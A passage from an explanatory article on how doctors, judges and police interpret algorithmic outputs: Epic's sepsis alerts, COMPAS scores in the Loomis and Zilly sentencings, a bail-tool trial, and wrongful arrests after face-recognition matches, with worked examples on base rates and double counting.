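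The whole-stay figures from Kamran and colleagues would mislead her even more, because they imply a multiplier of about 3.7, which would raise her estimate to 61%. A colleague who later reads the chart might see the doctor's suspicion, a course of antibiotics and an alert, and count them as three separate pieces of evidence.

An alert can still add information if it reflects a fact the doctor hasn't considered, such as a new laboratory result. She could check by comparing the scores before and after her orders and looking at what else changed in between. If the blood culture grows bacteria, that corroborates her suspicion, because neither the suspicion nor the alert produced the result.

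The Michigan researchers tested the software's accuracy, not how doctors interpreted its alerts, so we don't know how often doctors double count. The mistake could lead them to continue unnecessary antibiotics or stop looking for another explanation for the symptoms.

### The revised model

The 2026 review by Patel and colleagues covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with more than 2.3 million patients. Only three concern sepsis, and all three tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model. The model's pooled area under the curve was 0.65, with results at individual hospitals from 0.54 to 0.72. Two of the three studies come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping periods. The third covers nine other hospitals, and University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at those with more sepsis and more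 cancer patients. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic fairly objects that the review mostly covers its first-generation models.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own patients' records. It uses the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, an international standard based on suspected infection and organ damage. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

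The revised model is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the area was still between 0.80 and 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its median lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system.

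False alarms are still common. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so the same score can mean different things in different hospitals. The model is also unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which led the researchers to exclude 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan.

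Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, the Massachusetts health system. They hid the scores from staff so the model could not influence treatment. The area under the curve was 0.89 for the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 for one based on Medicare's and 0.85 for the CDC's. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21% of all encounters, and 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. They warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%.

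The 0.89 partly reflects an easier task, because about two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, and they very rarely had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the figure was 0.75.

Dutta and colleagues also repeated the Michigan test for leakage and report no significant loss of accuracy before doctors recognised sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, accuracy did not fall when they used only scores from before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. With scores from before the first lactate order, the area under the curve fell to 0.75, but another measure, which reflects how many flagged patients have sepsis, improved. The patients in this comparison may have been sicker, so the drop is hard to interpret. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the revised model depends much less on doctors' suspicion than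 the first version did.

Doctors' decisions still affect how researchers count cases. Studies based on hospital records usually identify suspected infection from cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis everyone missed counts as not having had it. It is also unclear how useful a few hours' warning is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, while the median warning in Dutta's study was 3.4 hours. However, sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written case than on a busy ward.

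### When staff ignore the alerts

Staff who see too many false or unnecessary alerts may stop paying attention to them, which is called *alert fatigue*. Alerts that repeat what doctors already know can contribute both to this and to the opposite problem, double counting. A doctor may take such an alert as confirmation, or she may learn to dismiss alerts like it and then miss the rare one that contains new information.

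Sepsis alerts increased quickly when the COVID-19 pandemic began. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so some of the extra alerts may have been justified.

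Hospitals can limit repeated alerts, for example by silencing them for eight hours after the first. In the 2026 study of four health systems, this would have greatly reduced the number of alerts, but it doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Raising the threshold for an alert does, but it also means missing more cases. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a hospital where an earlier screening process had produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged from it. For the replacement, the developers chose a threshold meant to avoid alert fatigue, and accepted that it would catch 76% of cases instead of their target of 80%.

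### Do the warnings save lives?

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had reported better outcomes with its model (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Dutta and colleagues identify only one study that suggests better outcomes. In it, Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the model.

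Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly prone to bias, partly because an alert can lead staff to diagnose more mild cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If an alert leads doctors to diagnose another 50 patients with mild sepsis who would have survived anyway, 20 of 150 die. The odds of death fall by 38% even though the alert hasn't saved anyone.

Better evidence for Epic's model comes from a randomised trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, which Wong and colleagues cite in their 2026 study. It tested the first version of the model in an emergency department, where warnings went to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients in the warning group got antibiotics sooner, but that alone doesn't show that fewer of them died.

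Kennedy reports in *Epic Sepsis Model Predictions May Have Limited Clinical Utility* that sepsis deaths fell by 17% after the University of California San Diego introduced a different system, COMPOSER, which monitors emergency patients using 150 variables. COMPOSER may have contributed to the fall, but so may other changes at the hospital over the same period.

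## A reoffending score used at sentencing

By 2016, judges in at least nine US states were seeing scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending before sentencing, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. One of the most widely used is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). It draws heavily on the defendant's criminal record, so, like some scores given to doctors, it partly repeats information the judge already has. In 2013, two Wisconsin judges cited COMPAS scores when they sent men to prison, although its designer had not built it for sentencing.

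### What a COMPAS score measures

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme, founded Northpointe (now equivant) in 1989 and developed COMPAS in the 1990s. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes it as a tool for deciding where to place offenders, how to supervise them and what help they need. A probation office might use it to decide who needs frequent meetings and who needs drug treatment.

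The full questionnaire has 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records. Besides past arrests, the questions cover work, schooling, friends and family, including whether a parent ever went to jail. They do not cover race. Most of the resulting scales describe needs, such as housing or substance abuse. Three predict behaviour: misconduct before trial, a new offence of any kind, and a new violent offence.

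The software calculates the violence score from the person's age, age at first arrest, history of violence, record of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and education. It multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Both ages have negative weights, so being younger, either now or at first arrest, raises the score. The manual describes a 51-year-old with several arrests for violence, the first at 33, who scores only 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8.

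The current offence doesn't count towards the violence score, because Northpointe found that it didn't help predict violence in general. That is reasonable for planning supervision, but a sentence also has to reflect how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame. Courts also often treat youth as a reason for leniency.

The scores from 1 to 10 are *deciles*. Northpointe ranked the raw scores of a comparison group, called the norm group, and divided the ranking into ten roughly equal parts. A raw score in the lowest tenth becomes a 1, and one in the highest tenth becomes a 10. Scores from 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The main norm group contains 7,381 people from prisons, jails, parole and probation across the United States, assessed in 2004 and 2005.

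An 8 therefore means that about 70% of the norm group had lower raw scores. It does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending, or even that reoffending is more likely than not. Its meaning also depends on the norm group, which each agency chooses. According to the manual, if the norm group were very violent, a low decile would not necessarily indicate a low risk of violence.

Deciles also hide how far apart people's raw scores are. On the general scale, the whole medium band covers only 0.6 points of raw score in the main norm group, while decile 10 alone covers 1.3. Small differences in the answers can therefore move someone near the middle into another band, and two people in decile 10 may have quite different raw scores.

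Researchers have to track what happens to people after they are scored to turn a decile into a probability. New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services did this for 16,303 people on probation and found that the rearrest rate rose with every decile. ProPublica followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of those COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years, but only 20% of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so.

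### How accurate the scores are

Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tools as the area under the curve, the measure used in the sepsis studies. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, gives ranges from two earlier reviews. The first row below comes from Northpointe's manual.

| Tools | Area under the curve |
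|---|---|
| COMPAS, seven studies | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Six tools used before trial, including COMPAS | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine tools used at sentencing | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| The same nine, only studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |

A tool with an AUC of 0.70 will rank someone who reoffends below someone who doesn't about three times in ten. This is clearly better than chance and useful for deciding which hundred people on a probation officer's list to see first, but much less useful for deciding what to do with one of them. Very few of the studies report calibration, so judges rarely know what probability a score stands for. Most studies measure reoffending by rearrests or new convictions, which miss unreported crimes and depend on how heavily the police patrol an area.

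COMPAS's errors also differ by race. Among defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend, ProPublica found that COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe disputes the analysis.

Part of the wider argument is about which comparison matters, because a score can be equally reliable for two groups and still wrongly flag a larger share of the people who do not reoffend in one of them. Suppose a tool flags 60% of the people who reoffend in each group, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 reoffend, it flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of those who do not reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 300 reoffend, it flags 180 of them and 120 others, so it wrongly flags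 17% of those who do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no tool can equalise all such measures unless the groups reoffend at the same rate.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

In 2013 prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting, believing he was the driver. Loomis said he had only driven the car afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to take the shooting charges into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) describes his sentencing.

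The judge received a presentence report on Loomis with an attached COMPAS assessment that rated him high on all three risk scales. The report said the scores were for choosing whom to help and what to work on during supervision. It warned that they "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the high scores were "factors in determining the appropriate sentence".

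Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his history on supervision and the risk assessment. Horne sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years. (ProPublica's figure of eight and a half years in prison includes time for an earlier parole violation.)

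In his remark, Horne treated Loomis's rank in a group as a fact about Loomis himself. Northpointe's manual, published a year earlier, says that its scales can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual". In the manual, Northpointe also says it expects staff to disagree with the computed score in about 10% of cases, and encourages them to override it when they do.

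At a later hearing, Horne said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings, and that without it the sentence "would have been exactly the same". But the score was poor corroboration because he was counting much of the same evidence twice, like the doctor whose own orders set off a sepsis alert. Loomis's COMPAS report listed 12 earlier arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Horne already had this history in front of him and cited it as a separate reason.

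He might still have learned something new from the score, since it also reflects answers about friends and drug use and weighs everyone's record by the same formula. But it probably added little. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a separate opinion, cites a study in which a model with only four inputs (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did.

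### What the Supreme Court allowed

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret, that he had not received an individualized sentence because the score described a group, and that the score took his sex into account. An expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

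In July 2016 the state Supreme Court unanimously rejected all three arguments. It held that Loomis could have checked the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record and argued that other facts made the score wrong. It also held that the sentence was still individual because the score was only one factor among several, and that taking sex into account made the tool more accurate because men reoffend more often than women. The court accepted Horne's account of his reasoning and concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight".

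For future cases, the court set limits. Judges may not use a risk score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list the limits, along with five cautions:

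- Northpointe has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
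- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the Department of Corrections to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The limits are hard to apply together. A judge may consider the score when assessing whether someone can live safely in the community. If the judge decides that they can't, the usual alternative is prison, so the score has helped determine whether they are imprisoned, which it is not supposed to do. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor, praised the opinion's analysis but told ProPublica that, other things being equal, a high score will make someone much less likely to avoid prison or get the minimum sentence.

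Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to draw the line more clearly, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS, meaning observe it and weigh it with other factors, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. The State of Wisconsin (2017) described the ruling in similar terms when it urged the US Supreme Court not to hear Loomis's appeal, and the Court declined to take the case. The distinction works for a judge who sentences by the score alone, but it helps less in ordinary cases. There is no reason to include a score in the report unless it can affect the sentence, and a score given any weight will sometimes change it.

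Northpointe's successor, equivant, simplified the outcome in the full title of its *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, which adds that the court "Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing". The text below the title does quote the condition that judges observe the limitations and cautions. However, the company's page for its *Practitioner’s Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) lists pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections as settings, but not sentencing.

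### Warnings that don't say how much to discount

The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* argues that the five cautions are unlikely to change how judges treat the score. They encourage scepticism without telling a judge how much to discount the score. A judge reading them learns that there are "questions" about minority offenders, but not which studies raised them or how serious the problem is. A judge could respond by ignoring the cautions, or by ignoring the score, which might mean missing low-risk people who don't need prison.

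None of the cautions contains a number that a judge could use, but the Broward County figures can be used to calculate an example. COMPAS labelled 52.3% of white defendants who reoffended as higher risk, and 23.5% of those who did not. For a white defendant, the label therefore multiplies the estimated odds of reoffending by 52.3 ÷ 23.5, or about 2.2. For a black defendant, the same calculation gives 72.0 ÷ 44.9, or about 1.6. If a judge knew only that 40% of similar defendants reoffend, the label would raise the estimate to about 60% for a white defendant and 52% for a black one.

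Even these figures would be too high for a judge who has read the file, because the record that raised the score has already raised the judge's estimate. They also come from Florida. Wisconsin had no equivalent study, and its Supreme Court could not make up for the missing evidence by requiring a caution about it.

The justices themselves had trouble understanding COMPAS. At oral argument they repeatedly asked both sides how it works and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson, who had dissented from the refusal, wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get". She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they consider it.

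The *Harvard Law Review* comment also points to pressure on judges to use the scores. Some states require risk assessments at sentencing, and prominent legal bodies endorse them, which suggests to judges that the assessments are reliable. A high score can also act as an anchor, leading a judge to lengthen a sentence without realising why. The comment adds that people find it hard to defy an algorithm and rarely do. Research on judges gives little support to that last claim, but at least one judge did say that a score had changed the sentence he imposed.

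### Paul Zilly's extra six months

In February 2013, six months before Loomis's sentencing, Paul Zilly appeared in court in Barron County, Wisconsin. The court had convicted him of stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. According to *Machine Bias*, the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail followed by supervision, and Zilly's lawyer agreed to a plea deal.

Judge James Babler had seen Zilly's COMPAS scores, which were high for violent crime and medium for reoffending in general. He said the risk assessment was "about as bad as it could be", although one of the scores was only medium. He rejected the deal and sentenced Zilly to two years in state prison and three years of supervision.

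Zilly appealed, and a public defender called Brennan as a witness. Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing. He had wanted to stay away from the courts and to reduce crime rather than punish it. He gradually softened on its use in court as he realised how many decisions judges make, but he still disliked the idea of basing a decision on COMPAS alone.

After hearing this, Babler reduced the prison term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given Zilly originally without COMPAS. By his own account, the score had added about six months. The score doesn't explain the whole difference between the plea deal and the first sentence, because Babler would apparently have exceeded the deal anyway.

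This is stronger evidence of overreach than anything in the Loomis case. Babler admitted that he had used a tool meant for planning supervision to lengthen a prison term. Horne used similar language in court but later denied that the score had made any difference. Neither judge could observe what he would have done without the score, and people's memories of how they used a machine's output are unreliable, as the experiments with pilots showed. But Babler's statement deserves more trust, because he was acknowledging a mistake while Horne was defending his sentence against a challenge.

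### A randomised trial at bail hearings

The best evidence on how judges usually behave comes from a trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest there, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether the person can leave on a signature bond, which requires no payment, or must first deposit cash bail. The PSA uses nine factors, mainly age and criminal history, to score two risks from 1 to 6, missing court and committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violence. A formula then combines the scores with local policy to recommend a decision.

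From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, commissioners saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases, all heard by a single judge, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
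| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges in this trial followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time. This figure doesn't measure the PSA's influence, because decisions matched the recommendations in 70% of cases even when the judge had not seen them. Showing judges the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, which removed about a fifth of the disagreements.

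Ben-Michael and colleagues examined whether showing the judge the PSA improved decisions. Nobody can observe how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can count how many were given cash bail unnecessarily. But random assignment makes the two halves of the trial alike, apart from chance, so each should contain the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If showing the PSA leads the judge to give signature bonds to ten more of these people, then ten fewer of them must be getting unnecessary cash bail. Researchers can also observe how many people given signature bonds miss court or offend, so they can calculate how the total error rate changed without knowing the rate itself.

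The error rate did not change significantly. Following the PSA's recommendation every time would have given worse results than the judge achieved with or without it, for both missed court dates and violent crime. This is mainly because it would have meant imposing cash bail on more people who did not need it.

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the trial's final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations, but there was no significant change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. For example, 28% of people in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Their tentative explanations are that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and that cash bail seemed to change the behaviour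 of only about 5% of those arrested.

The average effect was modest, but the effect on people with high scores was larger. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when commissioners could see the PSA, compared with 58% when they couldn't. Most of the others had to deposit up to $500. Commissioners often disagreed with the tool. Even so, a drop of 13 percentage points may have been too much, because people with high scores were only slightly more likely to get into trouble than people with low ones.

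### How often judges override the scores

Virginia introduced a risk score in the early 2000s to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies who could safely avoid prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reviewed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges often departed from the score's recommendations and that its influence declined over time. Judges tended to be more lenient than the recommendations because of characteristics such as a defendant's age, employment and marriage, but they gave longer sentences to black defendants. In a rough simulation, following every recommendation would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The simulation assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

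Whether an override helps depends on the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) examined pretrial decisions by 62 judges, all of whom had information that the algorithm lacked. Only some used it well and did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were less likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct.

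Judges can also make worse decisions by relying on their own judgement. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used a machine learning model to estimate defendants' risk and found that judges released people with a 75% risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48% risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of minor offences and jailing low-risk people accused of serious ones. In simulations, following the model's recommendations could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The model was more sophisticated than COMPAS or the PSA, and nobody has shown that judges would follow it.

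Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance on them. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted the tools. However, more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Good studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

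Their conclusion about modest effects is well supported, but the one about over-reliance is weaker, because a judge can override a score often and still give it too much weight in other cases. To rule that out, researchers would need to compare the judge's response with the score's accuracy, as in the Dane County figures for people who scored 5.

### What the averages can show about Loomis

These studies make it unlikely that most judges simply copy the score, and they are a good reason not to treat Zilly's case as typical. They can't show whether a score affected a particular sentence. If a score added six months to the sentences of 5 defendants in every 100 and had no effect on the others, the average sentence would rise by about nine days. Most studies couldn't detect that increase, but each of the five would spend an extra six months in prison.

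Effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail about equally often with and without the PSA, although the PSA brought more individual decisions into line with its recommendations. The trial also concerned bail, and the commissioner received a specific recommendation. Horne, by contrast, was choosing a prison sentence and had a bar chart of risk levels, with a warning not to use it for that purpose.

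A score probably has the most influence when the other evidence is evenly balanced. PBS Wisconsin describes a 2018 hearing in Dane County for Eddie Armstrong, who faced several misdemeanour charges and had missed court once before. The commissioner, Brian Asmus, called the cash bail decision a "close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. By Judge Horne's account, the Loomis case was not close, because the shooting charges and the long record were enough to rule out probation. Concluding that Horne was right from how judges behave on average would be another inference from a group to an individual.

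An appeal court can't rerun the hearing without the score, but it can check that the judge gave other reasons for the sentence, as Wisconsin now requires. That check might not have protected Zilly, because Babler could have justified two years by pointing to the thefts and Zilly's history, even though the extra six months came from COMPAS.

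## Face-recognition results used as grounds for arrest

Police use face-recognition software to identify suspects caught on camera. An officer submits a picture, and the software searches a database for people who look similar. Many police forces tell officers to treat the result only as a lead, much as the COMPAS report on Eric Loomis included a warning to the judge not to use it for sentencing. Some officers have nevertheless arrested people based on little more than a search result. The American Civil Liberties Union counts 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested this way in the United States (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). The true number could be higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology.

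### How a search produces a list

The software converts the suspect's picture, called the probe image, into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the face. Developers train the software to produce similar vectors for pictures of the same person and dissimilar vectors for pictures of different people. The software then compares the probe's vector with the stored vector of each face in the database, which might contain arrest photos, driver's licence photos or pictures from the internet. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the highest-scoring faces form a ranked *candidate list*.

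A real vector has many numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose the probe image becomes (0.6, 0.8), and two people in the database have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). A common way to compare vectors is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add the results. The first person gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second gets 0.6. The first person therefore goes to the top of the list, even if neither is the suspect. A vendor may then convert this score to another scale, such as 0 to 100.

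The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in an Ohio murder case, cites a Detroit police employee who testified that a face-recognition search there could return from 10 to 500 candidates. At most one person on a list can be the suspect, and he may be far from the top or missing. A blurred, dark or angled picture makes a wrong result more likely. So does a larger database, because it contains more people who look like the suspect. Clearview AI, which sells searches to police, has a database of more than 70 billion images from the internet.

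Errors also affect some racial groups more than others. The ACLU cites federal tests from several years ago in which some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Most of the people known to have been wrongly arrested after a face-recognition match are Black.

### Why a score of 93 is not a 93% chance

Suppose a database contains ten million people, and the software wrongly reports a match in one of every million comparisons between different people. A search then produces about ten false candidates on average. If the culprit isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong.

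To find the chance that a candidate is the culprit, we also need to know how likely the culprit is to be in the database and how often the software finds him when he is. Suppose these figures are 50% and 90%. In 100 searches, the software will flag about 45 culprits and about 1,000 innocent people, so only about 4% of the candidates are culprits.

As with a positive screening test, the result is still strong evidence. A match multiplies the odds that a particular person is the culprit by 900,000, from a starting chance of 1 in 20 million. (Detroit's former police chief said that if officers used only the technology to identify someone, it would be wrong about 96% of the time, which happens to fit the 4% in this example.)

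Suppose the threshold for reporting a match in this example was a score of 93. If police had instead searched a database of 1,000 people, with the same 50% chance that the culprit was in it, they could expect only 0.001 false candidates per search, and more than 99% of the candidates would be right. The same two photographs would get the same score in both searches, because the score depends only on them. But the chance that they show the same person would be about 4% in the original search and over 99% in the smaller one, so the score can't be the probability that the match is correct.

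A stricter threshold would help. If it cut false matches to one in 100 million comparisons and still found 80% of the culprits who were in the database, 100 searches would flag about 40 culprits and 10 innocent people. However, a strict threshold can miss the culprit, because a poor picture of him may get a low score even against his own photograph. If the software has no threshold and returns the closest faces, police will get a list of candidates whether or not the culprit is in the database.

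### Policies that call the result a lead

Police need *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds for suspicion, to arrest someone or search a home. Many of their policies state that a face-recognition result doesn't provide it. The Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which runs searches for police forces, calls its results "investigative leads" in a disclaimer on its reports and tells officers to verify identifications independently. Clearview likewise describes its results on its website as "indicative" and not "definitive".

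An investigator in the sheriff's office in Jacksonville, Florida, supplied the face-recognition result, a "93% match", that led to Robert Dillon's arrest, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man*. The sheriff, T.K. Waters, told local news that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face-recognition hit as probable cause.

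Much of what we know about the arrests of Dillon and three others comes from their lawsuits, and the courts have not yet decided what happened.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Dillon's complaint, the responding officer used his phone to photograph the security video on a screen instead of taking a copy of it. The pictures were grainy, and the man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

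The Jacksonville investigator ran these pictures through FACES, a system operated by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office. According to the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the system returned a list of possible matches that included Dillon. Dillon alleges that the officer in charge, Scott O'Connell, treated this result as a near-certain identification. A police report described it as a match with 93% confidence. O'Connell got an arrest warrant using the search result and a statement from a restaurant employee who had picked Dillon's photo out of a line-up.

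Several pieces of evidence counted against the match. Restaurant staff had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. A search of licence-plate cameras found no sign of his vehicles in Jacksonville Beach around the time of the crime, though he could have travelled another way. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026) reports that Dillon had told an officer by phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. His lawyers say that O'Connell omitted important evidence in Dillon's favour from the warrant application.

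The lawyers add that the man at the McDonald's was picking up an order placed in advance, so the restaurant might have had his contact and payment details. They believe police never asked for them. Deputies arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after Dillon's lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the crime.

### Jason Killinger and the "100 percent" match

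In September 2023 security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger as he was leaving. The casino's software had matched him, reportedly with 100% certainty, to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep on the premises. Killinger was carrying a Nevada driver's licence with his photo and a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how Officer Richard Jager called his supervisor about the conflict between the licence and the match. The supervisor told him to arrest Killinger so they could check his fingerprints.

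The fingerprints would have been corroboration independent of the software, but Jager arrested Killinger before anyone had checked them. Jager said he suspected that Killinger had accomplices at the state agency that issues driving licences. If so, the banned man had organised a conspiracy to get a false licence, apparently to return to a casino where he had fallen asleep. A software error was a much simpler explanation. A detective later watched police video of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger.

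In a January 2026 deposition, Jager took responsibility for the arrest. He said that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none, so the lack of corroboration in this case is not just an allegation. He also testified that his department customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification. Reno police had no policy on face recognition.

Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites a sworn statement by a former guard at the casino, who says that up to half of the alerts during his shifts were wrong. He says staff got up to a dozen false alerts a day with a score of 100%, some for people who looked nothing like the banned person. The casino's security director put the error rate at around 10%. Even at that rate, an officer who made arrests based on alerts alone would regularly arrest the wrong person.

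Even accurate software can produce frequent false alerts in a casino, because it makes so many comparisons. If 5,000 visitors a day walk past the cameras and 2,000 people are on the banned list, the software makes ten million comparisons a day. At one false match per million comparisons, it would produce about ten false alerts a day.

### Angela Lipps and a social media photo

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used fake identification to steal money from banks. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran a search with Clearview. Wendela reports in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the search returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee.

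Lipps alleges that a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, sought a warrant for her arrest without corroborating the result. According to her complaint, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had never been to North Dakota and didn't look like the woman on the security video, and no witness from the banks had identified her. Policies in West Fargo and the state of North Dakota forbid officers to rely on face recognition alone.

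Federal marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, and she spent nearly six months in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges after her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee during the thefts. She says she had lost her home, car and belongings by then. She is seeking $10 million from Heck and the city.

### Alain Vizcay Osorio and the unnamed "tools"

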